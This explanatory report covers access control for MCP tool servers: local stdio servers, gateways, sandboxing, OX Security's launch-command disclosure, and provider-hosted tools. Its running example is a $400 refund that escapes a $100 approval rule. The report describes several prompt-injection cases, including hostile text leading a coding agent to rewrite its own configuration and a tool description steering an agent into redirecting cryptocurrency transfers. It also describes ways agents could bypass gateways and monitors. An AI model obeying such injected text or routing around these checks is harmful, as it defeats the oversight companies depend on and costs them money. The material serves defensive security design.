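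The client usually doesn't log in to a local server. An older version of MCP's authorization rules, reproduced in the code repository *Model Context Protocol in OCaml*, advises stdio implementations not to follow those rules and to take credentials from the environment instead. This makes sense because only the program that started the server can write to its input stream. But it removes the controls that tokens make possible for remote servers. The shop's identity provider isn't involved in starting the local refund server, and the server has no token to check.

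A local server's credential tends to be a long-lived key in a file or an environment variable. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes a somewhat safer option, in which the editor asks for the key when the server first starts and then saves it in secure storage. This keeps the key out of files that people share or commit to a code repository. The running server still receives the key, though, and an agent with shell access under the same account might find it too.

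A server written in good faith can also give an agent more access to files than its developer intended. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) looked for this problem in open-source local servers using static analysis, which examines code without running it. The analysis returned results for 4,292 servers and flagged possible vulnerabilities in about two-thirds of them (2,818). The study confirms flaws separately by running the tools. The two-thirds figure can't be generalized to all local servers, because the 4,292 were only a fifth of the study's catalogue and had to pass several filters.

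### A $400 refund from an employee's laptop

Suppose a developer at the shop wrote the local refund server for testing, and a support employee copied it along with its configuration. The gateway still works, and the official refund server is still behind it. A customer asks for a $400 refund, and the employee's agent finds the local `issue_refund` tool in its tool list.

| Question | The $400 refund |
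|---|---|
| Who sends the call? | The agent application on the laptop, through its MCP client |
| Over what channel? | One line written to the refund server's standard input |
| Where does it run? | On the laptop, under the employee's account |
| Whose credential does it use? | The payment key in the server's environment |
| Which component could refuse it? | The agent application, the local refund server or the payment processor |

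The employee is the only person who might see the amount before the money is sent. If the application shows an approval prompt, she sees a request for $400 from a customer she has been talking to, and she'll probably approve it. The $100 rule is in the gateway's configuration, so the local server doesn't apply it unless the developer copied it into the server's code.

MCP lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive, and some applications might use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. In Afsar's sample of working local servers, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools carried no such labels. An application that relies on labels can't distinguish an unlabelled refund tool from an unlabelled lookup tool. Even when a tool is labelled, the label is only the server's own description of it.

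The shop could find the refund afterwards by comparing the payment processor's records with the gateway's log, but if both servers use the same key, it can't tell from the processor's records alone which one issued the refund. The most reliable fix is to replace the key and give the new one only to the server behind the gateway. The employee can then keep her copy of the program, but it can't pay anyone. If the developer needs a local version, a separate key with a low limit at the processor, or one that works only with test payments, would contain the damage.

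### Consent before the launch, sandboxing after it

Most of the MCP maintainers' requirements for local servers apply at installation. Some clients let users install a server by clicking a link that contains the command to run. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) proposed that these clients must first show the full command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and proceed only if the user explicitly agrees. The proposal is now final, and the project's security guidance repeats the requirement.

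The dialog helps when a link hides an obviously harmful command. But for an ordinary server it shows something like `node refund-server.js`, and hardly anyone could tell from that what the program does. Delimarsky concedes that users may approve malicious commands anyway and that attackers may disguise them. The requirement also covers only new one-click installations, so it doesn't apply when an employee adds a server by editing the file herself.

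Approving a server and approving its calls are separate decisions, and a product may control one without the other. Kilo, which makes a coding agent, documents that its MCP permissions apply to tool calls but not to starting local servers. Claude Code prompts the user before it starts a server defined in a project's shared configuration file, and a newly downloaded repository can't approve its own servers. A local server's code runs as soon as the client launches it, before there is any tool call for a gateway to check.

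The security guidance says clients "should" run local servers in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and network destinations a server can reach once it is running. The server should start with few privileges and get more only when the user grants them. This recommendation is weaker than the "must" that applies to the consent dialog, and products differ a good deal in how far they follow the sandbox recommendation.

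Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Local MCP servers run outside it "with your full access", as Anthropic puts it, though a user who turns the sandbox on might assume it covers them too. To sandbox the servers, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

VS Code has been able to sandbox individual stdio servers since version 1.112, released on March 18, 2026, according to awesome-ai-radar's *VS Code 1.112 Ships MCP Server Sandboxing and Expanded Agent Autonomy*. The feature works on macOS and Linux but not on Windows, and the user has to enable it for each server in the editor's own configuration format. The settings can, for instance, block a server's access to the user's SSH keys and limit its network access to named domains.

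When VS Code sandboxes a server, it automatically approves that server's tool calls, on the reasoning that the server runs in a controlled environment. This suits a tool whose worst effects would be on the laptop, but the refund server does its damage at the payment processor, and the sandbox has to allow that domain for the tool to work. Sandboxing the refund server would protect the employee's files from it, but would also remove the one prompt that might have stopped the $400 refund.

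### The April 2026 disclosure

In April 2026, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the security company OX Security, drew wide attention to the way applications start stdio servers, which it called a critical, systemic vulnerability at the core of MCP. The official software development kits (SDKs), on which many MCP applications rely, start a local server by running whatever command the application supplies. This is harmless if the user or developer chose the command. But in some applications, outsiders could influence the command and so run programs of their choice on the machine. They could do this, for instance, through a web form for adding servers or through hostile text that led a coding agent to change its own configuration.

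The command doesn't have to start a working MCP server. The client can't tell whether it did until it tries to communicate with the server, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* stresses that the command has already run by then.

OX put the scale at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count reflects the SDKs' popularity more than exposure, because it includes applications in which no outsider can influence the command. The figure of 200,000 is an upper estimate. The firmest evidence comes from OX's own casework, in which it ran commands on six live production platforms and made over 30 disclosures to individual projects.

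OX's table lists ten affected products, each with a CVE number, the public identifier for a known security flaw (two products share one number). OX rated nine of the flaws critical and one high. At publication, three products had patches: LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT. The table listed six others, including the coding editor Windsurf, only as reported, and one as having a warning. OX also considered Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but of these five editors, only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user.

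OX had asked Anthropic to fix the SDKs themselves, for example by having them run only commands on a permitted list or commands declared in a manifest. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", the only word it put on record. According to OX, Anthropic also described the design as a secure default and left it to developers to sanitize their inputs. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this fuller account comes from OX alone. Anthropic did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

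Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states the project's position more clearly. The SDK doesn't defend a client and a stdio server from each other, because a malicious server can run any code once somebody starts it, and a malicious client fully controls the server it launched. The policy states, "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", and anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the privilege boundary themselves. This is reasonable when the same person chose both the client and the server. In OX's worst cases, though, a third party chooses the command, and the policy's summary of the stdio boundary doesn't really address that.

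VentureBeat gives the best technical argument for leaving the SDKs alone, which is that filtering commands would either break the transport or move the harmful part one layer down. The function exists to start programs, and many legitimate servers start through general tools that download and run whatever package their arguments name. Upsonic, one of the products in OX's table, supports the argument because it already had a list of permitted commands and attackers could get past it through the arguments. OX's manifest rule looks more promising because it would stop a web form from supplying an arbitrary command. Its protection would still depend on who writes the manifests, and OX got a harmless test entry, made to look like a malicious server, into 9 of the 11 MCP registries it tried.

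In the July 2026 specification, the client still launches the server as a subprocess, and there is no list of permitted commands. Individual products have changed, though not always in response to OX. VS Code released its sandbox a month before the disclosure. According to the Model Context Protocol community pages, MCP's Security Interest Group now lists process isolation for stdio among the topics it shares with the working group on transports, so the protocol may eventually include something stronger than advice.

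The disclosure matters to a company with a gateway mainly because the harmful command takes effect before the first MCP message. A component that checks tool calls therefore can't catch the command, even if it sits directly between client and server. The company has to control which commands a client may launch, using the allowlists covered under client policy in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

### Why developers still choose stdio

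The previous version of the Model Context Protocol specification recommended that clients support stdio whenever possible. The same page lists precautions for local HTTP servers, which should listen only on the machine's loopback address and authenticate every connection. They must also check where each request comes from, because a hostile website can otherwise use a visitor's browser to reach servers on the same machine. A stdio server doesn't need these precautions because it has no open port. The project's security guidance recommends stdio for local servers because it limits access to the client that started them.

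Remote servers are often poorly secured by comparison. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Companies use HashiCorp's Vault to store passwords and keys. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* recommends running the Vault MCP server locally to limit its exposure, with stdio as the default transport.

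Stdio offers little speed advantage over HTTP when the server runs on the same machine as the client. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) timed 100 calls to a minimal server over each transport on one machine, and both transports added well under a millisecond. A trip across a network takes hundreds of times longer, so nearly all the time saved comes from running the server locally.

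Stdio also fits tools that should act with the user's own authority. A server that runs a project's tests or searches its source code needs the files on the laptop, and the employee could have done the same work by hand. No shared service account hides who was responsible, as one did with Snap's first central gateway. The objection is that this authority is too broad. An employee may be entitled to read every file in her home directory, but that doesn't mean every server she installs should be able to, or that an agent should use those servers without leaving a record her company can check.

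Stdio mainly protects a server from outsiders on the network, but it also shuts out the shop's gateway, which is there to control the shop's own agents. How much this matters depends on the tool. The refund server needs nothing from the laptop, so the shop can move it behind the gateway and lose very little. A server that edits local source code has to run where the files are, so the shop has to rely on the client's approval prompts and a sandbox, or on a gateway that also runs on the laptop.

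## Docker MCP Gateway, agentgateway and other tools that run local servers for the client

A gateway can check calls to a local server if it starts the server itself. The client's configuration then needs only one entry, for the gateway, and each call to the refund server passes through the gateway. Docker MCP Gateway, agentgateway and IBM's ContextForge work this way. They differ in what they check and how tightly they confine the server, and none of them by itself stops a client from starting a server directly.

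### The process tree before and after

When the agent application on a support employee's laptop starts its own servers, the process tree might look like this:

```
agent application
├── node refund-server.js      (has the payment key)
└── node files-server.js
```

Docker makes software for running programs in containers, which give each program its own view of a machine's files, processes and network. To connect VS Code to the gateway, Docker has the user add a single stdio server whose command is `docker mcp gateway run`. The editor starts the gateway as it would any local server, and the gateway starts the others:

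```
agent application
└── docker mcp gateway run --profile support
    ├── docker run ... refund-server   → container
    └── docker run ... files-server    → container
```

In a startup log reproduced by Collabnix, a site for Docker users, the gateway issues a `docker run` command for a server and communicates with it over stdio. Docker's engine is the parent of the containers, but their input and output streams connect to the gateway.

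agentgateway is an open-source proxy for agent traffic. It usually starts separately, and clients connect to it over HTTP, so the agent application no longer has any tool servers as children:

```
agent application  ── HTTP, port 3000 ──>  agentgateway

└── node refund-server.js
```

In both arrangements, the refund server still receives its `tools/call` message as a line on standard input, but the gateway now writes that line and can block the call by not writing it.

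### Docker MCP Gateway

When the employee's agent calls the refund tool, the gateway looks up which server offers it. According to Docker, the gateway then starts that server's container if it isn't already running, injects the credentials, applies the security restrictions and forwards the request. The result returns the same way. A profile is a named collection of servers, and it determines which servers a client can use. The support team's profile could leave out the developers' database tools, for example.

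By default, the gateway logs tool calls and blocks messages in either direction that appear to contain secrets such as passwords or keys. When Docker launched the gateway in July 2025, users had to switch on both features (Docker, 2025). By default, the gateway still does not check the signatures on server images or block forbidden network destinations, according to Docker's current option list.

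None of this would stop a $400 refund, because it contains no secret and comes from an approved server. The gateway can also run programs called interceptors before or after a call. The shop would presumably have to write one to apply its $100 rule.

Containers protect the employee's laptop better than the shop's money. Each server gets at most one processor core and 2 GB of memory, and it can't read the laptop's files unless the user grants access, so the refund server can no longer read the employee's SSH keys and documents. But the launch command in Collabnix's log puts the container on Docker's ordinary bridge network, which allows outgoing connections. Unless the shop turns on network blocking, a malicious server could still send whatever it receives, including the payment key, to an outside address.

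Running a local server in a container isolates it but doesn't check the tool calls it receives. Docker's *Securing Model Context Protocol* gives a client configuration that starts a server directly with `docker run`. The client then writes straight to the server's input stream, so the calls don't pass through a gateway. A company whose local servers run in containers still has to find out whether a gateway started them.

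### agentgateway

agentgateway provides the check without the container. Its configuration for the refund server could look like this, leaving out the settings that verify the caller's token:

```yaml
mcp:
  port: 3000
  policies:
    mcpAuthorization:
      rules:
      - 'mcp.tool.name == "issue_refund" && "support" in jwt.roles'
  targets:
  - name: refunds
    stdio:
      cmd: node
      args: ["refund-server.js"]
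```

The last lines contain the command that used to be in the client's configuration. A target can also be a remote server, which agentgateway contacts over Streamable HTTP, so local and remote tools can share one address.

The rule allows the refund tool only to callers whose token lists the "support" role. Jausovec (2026) explains in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway* that the gateway applies such rules twice. It removes forbidden tools from the client's tool list, then checks again when a call arrives. If a configuration contains any "allow" rule, the gateway denies everything that no "allow" rule matches. If it contains only "deny" rules, tools that a server adds later are available immediately.

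These rules can't check the refund amount. According to agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, a tool's arguments become available only after the call has finished, and only to the access log. The log could show a $400 refund only after the shop has paid it. To check the amount first, the shop has to run a separate service that receives each call from the gateway before the server does. This service can reject the call, change its parameters or redact the result. Jausovec recommends setting the gateway to deny calls when the service is down, which is clearly right for refunds.

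The refund server still runs as an ordinary process, now started by agentgateway. The agentgateway documentation describes no sandbox for such processes, so the server presumably has the same access as the account that runs agentgateway. If that is the employee's account, her files are as exposed as before.

agentgateway's *stdio Transport* lists the sharing of one server among several clients as an advantage over direct stdio. But if ten employees share the refund server, they share its payment key, and the server can't tell them apart. The shop then has to rely on agentgateway to authenticate each caller and record who asked for which refund.

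On the open port, agentgateway's introductory configuration accepts browser requests from any website and requires no authentication. That is fine for its test server but would be dangerous for one that issues refunds. By default, agentgateway also waits only ten seconds for a stdio server to answer before returning an error. If a slow payment processor causes that error, a retry could refund the customer twice, as it could after a server crash.

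### ContextForge and its bridge

IBM's ContextForge uses two programs. The main gateway runs as a Python process or in a container. According to IBM Developer, administrators can register tool servers through its web interface. The project's description, reproduced by Claude Marketplaces, also lists authentication, rate limits and call tracing. A smaller program, the bridge, starts a stdio server and makes it available over HTTP.

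IBM's *MCP Gateway Transport Bridge (mcpgateway.translate)* describes the bridge as a protocol converter without the full gateway's features. By default, the bridge accepts connections only from the same machine, but none of its listed options appears to make those callers authenticate. If the shop registers a bridged refund server with ContextForge, another program on that machine could probably call the bridge directly and skip ContextForge's checks.

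The bridge can avoid the shared-key problem by copying a credential from a request's header into the server's environment. Each employee's calls then run under her own account with the outside service, but the bridge has to restart the server with the new value for each request.

| | Docker MCP Gateway | agentgateway | ContextForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transports towards the client | stdio by default, or HTTP | HTTP | HTTP and WebSocket |
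| How it reaches a local server | stdio, into a container | stdio, to a child process | Through the bridge, which uses stdio |
| Where it runs | On a laptop with Docker Desktop, or on another machine with Docker's engine | On a laptop or a central server | On a laptop or a central server |
| What it checks | Secrets in messages; optionally image signatures and custom rules | Caller, tool and server; arguments through an extra service | Caller and request rate |
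| What isolates the server | Its own container | Nothing documented | Nothing documented for the bridge |

A company can run servers in containers with the other two products by having them launch `docker run` instead of `node`. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* requires stdio servers to run in containers in the gateway for GitHub's automated workflows.

### AgentBound's declared permissions

Someone must still decide which files and network addresses a server in a container may use. Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound, in which each server has a manifest listing the access it needs, much as an Android app's manifest lists camera access. They started from Android's permissions, removed those that only make sense on a phone, and added desktop ones such as reading environment variables.

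A manifest lists general capabilities, such as "outgoing network access". At launch, AgentBound prompts the user to approve specific permissions, such as access to one web address or read-only access to one folder. It then starts the server in a Docker container that blocks everything else. The server's code doesn't need to change.

For the refund server, the manifest would declare network access and one environment variable, and the user would approve the payment processor's address and the payment key. A tampered refund server could then no longer send the key to any other address. It could still issue a $400 refund, because AgentBound restricts what the server process can reach but has no rules about tool calls. The shop would also need a gateway to control those calls.

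The researchers selected the 300 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars from a public directory and could download 296 of them. Language models read each server's code and documentation and wrote its manifest. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% didn't respond. Seventeen developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is 17 out of only 21 settled answers.

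A manual check of 48 servers gives firmer evidence. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand, and the generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions about capabilities (96.4%). Most of those decisions are easy, since few servers need capabilities such as microphone access, and only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 errors, 23 were omitted capabilities, which would make a server fail rather than give it too much access.

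The researchers then tested AgentBound against malicious servers, including one they wrote to steal an SSH key. The server succeeded without AgentBound. It could read the key but not send it when the network was blocked, and it couldn't read the key under full restrictions. Across two public collections of 14 attack servers, AgentBound stopped nine attacks that went outside the permitted resources. It didn't stop a time-zone server whose tool description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The agent made those transfers through a different, legitimate server, to an address that server was allowed to contact.

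The slowdown is small. Starting a server took roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds longer on a Mac and up to about 400 milliseconds longer on Linux. Once the server was running, common operations such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux.

AgentBound installs the server's package inside the container before it restricts the network, because the installation needs a download. Malicious code that runs during installation would presumably have unrestricted network access, though no access to the user's files.

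### On the laptop, in the centre, or both

A gateway on the laptop can read the full arguments and results of local calls, and it can run tools that need local files. But it can't monitor calls on other machines, and its rules and logs are on a computer the employee uses every day.

A central gateway reverses this. Docker sells one called Docker MCP Enterprise Gateway, which runs in the customer's cloud account or on a private cluster without internet access. It authenticates each user through the company's identity provider, applies policy to each call and takes credentials from the company's secret store only when a tool runs. Companies can also run agentgateway centrally. Istio's *Use agentgateway* describes how Istio, a service mesh, can configure it inside a Kubernetes cluster.

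The central gateway records every employee's calls in one place, and the payment key never has to be on a laptop. However, it doesn't receive calls to a stdio server that a client starts locally, and it can't run servers that need files on the laptop.

The combined arrangement puts a gateway on each laptop and has it fetch its rules from the company. Docker does this in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents inside small virtual machines. The Sandboxes gateway is separate from the one in Docker Desktop. The agent gets one MCP address, while Docker keeps the list of servers and their credentials on the laptop, outside the virtual machine. Administrators write the rules in a web console, and Docker's *Organization policies* says changes reach laptops within five minutes and replace any rules the developer has set. The feature requires a paid subscription.

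This gateway can apply the shop's threshold without extra software, because its rules can refer to a tool's arguments. Adapted from an example in Docker's *MCP policy reference*, the rule would be:

```
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when {
  resource in MCP::Server::"refunds" &&
  resource.name == "issue_refund" &&
  context has args &&
  context.args has amount &&
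  context.args.amount <= 100
};
```

The gateway denies any call that no rule permits, so a $400 refund fails unless a broader rule allows it. The shop writes the limit as a permission. If it instead permitted everything and forbade refunds above $100, a call in which the gateway couldn't find the amount would go through, because it wouldn't match the prohibition.

According to Docker's *MCP access policies*, the gateway's approval feature sends the confirmation request to the client that made the call, and the prompt leaves out the arguments. So the employee would confirm her own agent's refund without seeing the amount in the prompt, and a client running unattended could confirm it automatically. Since this doesn't replace approval by the shop's supervisor, the shop could leave larger refunds to a central gateway that sends them to the supervisor.

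Local stdio servers in this arrangement run on the laptop, outside the virtual machine that confines the agent. The gateway checks calls to them, but the servers can access the laptop's files. An administrator can block developers from registering such servers, but existing registrations remain. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, instead runs both the gateway and the servers inside the sandbox.

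Docker's central policies apply only to MCP calls that reach its gateway, although Docker (2026) said when it launched them in May 2026 that every MCP call goes through its policy engine, with "no bypass path". Docker's documentation contrasts the gateway with servers that a user configures directly in an agent such as Claude Code. An agent running outside a sandbox can use such a server without going through the gateway. The gateway also permits everything if MCP policy enforcement isn't active for a user, so a company using the gateway has to confirm that enforcement is active for each employee.

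### Who controls the gateway

A gateway that starts containers needs control of Docker's engine, which on a standard Linux installation amounts to administrator rights over the machine. Docker has fixed a flaw in its gateway, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026), that let a malicious container image run code on the user's machine. The flaw is evidence that a company using a gateway to launch servers must also trust the gateway's own code. This is why Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be small enough to verify.

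His requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor is harder to meet on a laptop. Whoever controls the machine can quit the gateway, change its settings or uninstall it. Quitting or uninstalling it disables the tools if the client has no other route to them, and somebody will probably notice. But if the old `node refund-server.js` entry is still in the client's configuration, the refund tool keeps working without the gateway, and the missing log entries are easy to overlook.

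An employee can leave the approved gateway on and still bypass it by adding a local server directly to the client. A coding agent with permission to edit its own configuration could do the same. The company therefore also needs to control which servers the client may start, and managed client policies in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot are meant to do this.

Software that records process launches on company laptops could help find the exceptions. With Docker's stdio setup, the gateway should be the only MCP server directly under the agent application, and with agentgateway over HTTP there should be none. A `node refund-server.js` process directly under the agent application would mean the client had started the server itself. Coding agents also start many ordinary programs, such as compilers and test runners, so the company would need a list of known server commands to pick out the MCP servers.

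## Tools run by OpenAI and Anthropic outside the customer's network

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tools that they run on their own infrastructure or call from it. The customer's software sends a request to the model and gets back an answer, along with a record of the tool calls the provider made. A gateway inside the customer's network handles none of these calls unless the customer arranges for the provider to call the gateway. Checking laptops for unexpected server processes doesn't help either, because the calls don't start on a laptop.

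### One request to OpenAI's Responses API

The Responses API is the interface through which other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. A program can name a remote MCP server in its request, and OpenAI then acts as the MCP client. The server needs an address on the public internet, or a tunnel of the kind that the next case describes. Suppose a developer at the shop has published the refund server and the support application sends this:

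```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6.2-astra",
  "tools": [{
    "type": "mcp",
    "server_label": "refunds",
    "server_url": "https://refunds.shop.example/mcp",
    "authorization": "<access token>",
    "allowed_tools": ["look_up_order", "issue_refund"],
    "require_approval": "never"
  }],
  "input": "Order A-2071 arrived broken. Refund the $400."
}
```

The documentation from OpenAI describes the steps that follow. The right-hand column shows which of them the shop's network carries.

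| Step | Does the shop's network carry it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The application sends the request to OpenAI. | Yes |
| 2. OpenAI's API fetches the tool list from the refund server. | Only as incoming traffic, if the shop hosts the server |
| 3. The model chooses `issue_refund` and writes the arguments. | No |
| 4. OpenAI's API sends the call to the refund server, which instructs the payment processor. | Only if the shop hosts the server |
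| 5. OpenAI's API adds the result to the model's context, and the model continues. | No |
| 6. OpenAI returns the finished response to the application. | Yes |

Steps 3 to 5 can repeat several times within one request. The response contains an `mcp_list_tools` item with the tool list and an `mcp_call` item for each call, roughly like this:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp_call",
  "server_label": "refunds",
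  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\":\"A-2071\",\"amount\":400}",
  "output": "Refund completed",
  "error": null
}
```

The record is complete, with the arguments and the server's reply, but the $400 has already left the account when the application receives it.

The shop might not host the server itself. OpenAI recommends official servers hosted by the service providers, such as the one from the payments company Stripe. If the shop's payment processor offers such a server, steps 2 to 5 happen entirely between other companies' machines.

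The most important line here is the last one in the tool entry, `"require_approval": "never"`. Without it, the API would have stopped after step 3 and returned an `mcp_approval_request` item with the tool's name and arguments. The application would then have had to approve the call in a second request, and each approval covers only one call.

### Claude's server tools and MCP connector

Anthropic's *Tool reference* divides the company's tools into server tools, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure, and client tools, which the customer's application runs. Web search, web fetch and code execution are server tools. The Bash, text editor, computer use and memory tools are client tools, although Anthropic defines their format. A reviewer can easily confuse the two kinds, because the Bash tool runs shell commands on the customer's side, while the code execution tool can run similar commands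 in a container at Anthropic.

For a web search, the application lists the tool in its request and Claude writes a query. Anthropic's API then runs the search and gives Claude the results. The response contains a `server_tool_use` block with the query and a matching block with the results. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the application has nothing to execute. Web fetch and code execution work the same way, so the customer's network carries only the request and the response.

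A `server_tool_use` block usually describes a call that the API has already executed, but there are two exceptions. If Claude calls a server tool and a client tool together, the API returns both requests and runs the server tool only after the application sends back the client tool's result. The API can also pause a long turn just before a server tool runs. In both cases the application could prevent the call by not continuing the conversation. The shop can't use this as an approval step, because whether a call waits depends on which tools Claude combines and how long the turn takes. Auditors need to know that a block without a matching result records a call that may never have run.

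Anthropic's *MCP connector*, which is in beta, gives Claude the same capability that OpenAI's MCP tool gives OpenAI's models. The request specifies a server and its token, and a separate "toolset" entry switches individual tools on or off. Anthropic connects to the server and returns each call in an `mcp_tool_use` block, followed by a result block. The connector has no documented setting for requiring approval of individual calls. If the toolset enables `issue_refund`, which it does by default, Claude can refund $400 within a single request.

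Blocking tools by name can fail silently. If the configuration disables a tool that the server doesn't offer, Anthropic logs a warning on its own side and returns no error. Refunds therefore stay enabled if a developer misspells `issue_refund` in the list of disabled tools, or if the server operator later renames the tool. Disabling everything by default and enabling only the tools the agent needs avoids both problems. A newer beta option also lets the customer pin the tool list, so that a server can't add or redefine tools partway through a conversation. Pinning presumably can't detect a server that changes what a tool does but keeps its description.

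### Connectors in an employee's account

Employees mostly use these models through applications such as ChatGPT and Claude Desktop, where a connector links an outside service to the user's account with the provider. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Claude connects to a custom connector's server from Anthropic's cloud, whichever application the employee uses. This is true even of Claude Desktop and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, which both run on the employee's machine. If a support employee asks Claude Desktop to issue a refund through a connector, her laptop contacts only Anthropic.

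Claude Desktop can also start local servers from a configuration file, and these do use the laptop's network. The same application can therefore reach one refund tool through Anthropic and another through a subprocess on the laptop. A company that finds no MCP servers in the configuration file still has to check the account's connectors.

ChatGPT behaves much the same way. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT connects only to remote servers, so a local server needs a tunnel. OpenAI now calls connectors "apps", and its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that all app traffic, including calls to custom MCP servers, comes from OpenAI's IP address ranges.

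The company's firewall can probably record that the employee contacted Anthropic or OpenAI, but the connection looks like ordinary chat. A shop that hosts the refund server can log the incoming call and could refuse it. Anthropic's *IP addresses* page lists the addresses from which Anthropic makes MCP calls, so the shop's firewall could accept calls only from those.

That rule also admits calls from people outside the shop. Anthropic's *Network requirements* says that Anthropic's services share the range and that customers can't get dedicated addresses. Another Claude customer who knew the refund server's address could presumably add it as a custom connector, and those calls would come from the same range. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* similarly warns that an address identifies OpenAI's network, not a particular user or workspace. It lists ranges for ChatGPT integrations and for the cloud version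 of the coding agent Codex, but none for the Responses API.

ChatGPT can also prove its identity with a client certificate, through mutual TLS. This is weaker than mutual TLS between a gateway and the server behind it, because OpenAI manages the certificate and it identifies only ChatGPT in general. The refund server still has to check a token for the individual user. A server with no authentication would accept calls from any ChatGPT workspace.

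The providers also hold the credentials for account-level connectors. Anthropic keeps them encrypted in a token vault and deletes them when the user disconnects the connector. Some connectors use a fixed API key that everyone in the organization shares, so the refund server probably can't use it to identify which employee asked for the refund.

| Question | $400 refund through the Responses API | $400 refund through a Claude connector |
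|---|---|---|
| Who sends the call? | OpenAI, for the shop's application | Anthropic, for an employee |
| Over what channel? | HTTPS from OpenAI to the refund server | HTTPS from Anthropic to the refund server |
| Where does it run? | On the refund server | On the refund server |
| Whose credential does it use? | The token in the application's request, then the server's payment key | The token or key in Anthropic's vault, then the server's payment key |
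| Which component could refuse it? | The application if approval is on, a model proxy, OpenAI, the refund server or the payment processor | Claude's approval prompt, Anthropic, the refund server or the payment processor |

### What a model proxy can and can't control

A model proxy relays the first and last steps of the Responses API exchange, so it can act only on the fields in the request and the response. It can refuse a request, or rewrite it before forwarding it. For example, it could delete the refund server from the list of tools, remove `issue_refund` from `allowed_tools`, or change `require_approval` from "never" to "always". In a request to Claude, it could disable tools in the toolset or add a list of permitted domains to a web search. When the response arrives, it can log the `mcp_call`, `mcp_tool_use` and `server_tool_use` records.

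The proxy can't intercept the call because OpenAI's connection to the refund server never passes through it. Withholding the response from the application doesn't reverse the $400 refund. If the provider streams its response, the proxy may receive the start of a call slightly before the result, but closing the connection then wouldn't reliably stop the payment.

OpenAI's approvals let the proxy check calls before they run. If the proxy turns approvals on, the API stops before every call, and the application's approval has to pass through the proxy to reach OpenAI. The proxy could then enforce the shop's $100 rule by holding the approval until a supervisor agrees. The approval identifies the pending call without repeating the amount, so the proxy has to store the amount from OpenAI's earlier response. A proxy that inspects each message separately would miss it. The API's format allows a proxy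 to enforce the rule this way, but a buyer would have to ask whether a particular product does.

Claude's connector has no such pause. A proxy has to allow or block the refund tool before the model sets the amount, so it can only allow all refunds or none.

A proxy's rules also have to change when providers change their formats. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, recent versions of that tool let Claude write code that filters the search results, and the API supplies the code execution automatically. A proxy that rejects any request naming the code execution tool would let such a search through, because the request doesn't have to name that tool. To prevent this, the proxy has to set the search tool's `allowed_callers` to "direct", which restricts it to direct calls.

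Another setting, `response_inclusion`, lets the application omit from the response any searches that ran inside a completed code execution call. The searches still happen, but a proxy that builds its log from the response would not record their queries. The proxy can prevent this by overwriting the setting with "full". It should also cover Anthropic's batch interface, which accepts both server tools and MCP servers. A list of approved tool types and versions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it also blocks tools that Anthropic adds later.

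An application with its own API key and an open route to the provider can skip the proxy. The shop can limit what these direct requests can do by keeping the refund server's access token only in the proxy, which adds it to approved requests. OpenAI doesn't store the token, so every request that uses the server has to include it, and Anthropic's connector also takes the token from the request. A direct request without the token can still reach the model but can't authenticate to the refund server.

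These measures are unlikely to help with account-level connectors. The employee's application contacts the provider's service, and her account already contains the server's address and credentials. The proxy handles API traffic from the shop's own programs, so it does not receive a request that it could remove the connector from.

### The $400 refund at each of the providers' controls

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer ways to restrict tool calls, but few of these ways can express the shop's rule that a supervisor must approve refunds above $100.

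| Control | Who sets it | What happens to the $400 refund | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` in OpenAI's API | The developer | It fails if the list omits the refund tool. | OpenAI |
| `require_approval` in OpenAI's API | The developer; on by default | It waits for the application's answer. | OpenAI, following the application's decision |
| Claude's MCP toolset | The developer | It fails if the toolset disables the refund tool. | Anthropic |
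| Claude's domain lists and `max_uses` | The developer | They have no effect on it. | Anthropic |
| Claude's tool approvals for connectors | The employee | It waits for her, unless she chose "Allow always". | Anthropic, following the employee's decision |
| App access and actions in ChatGPT | A workspace administrator | It fails if the administrator has switched off the app or its refund action. | OpenAI |
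| App permissions in ChatGPT | A workspace administrator | It may wait for the employee, fail or go through. | OpenAI, sometimes following the employee's decision |
| Parameter constraints in ChatGPT | A workspace administrator | It fails if a constraint can express the limit. | OpenAI |

OpenAI's API approval comes closest to what the shop wants. The application could approve refunds of up to $100 automatically and send the others to a supervisor. But the application's own code controls approval, and a developer can turn it off by changing one word. The shop needs a proxy or a code review to make sure it stays on.

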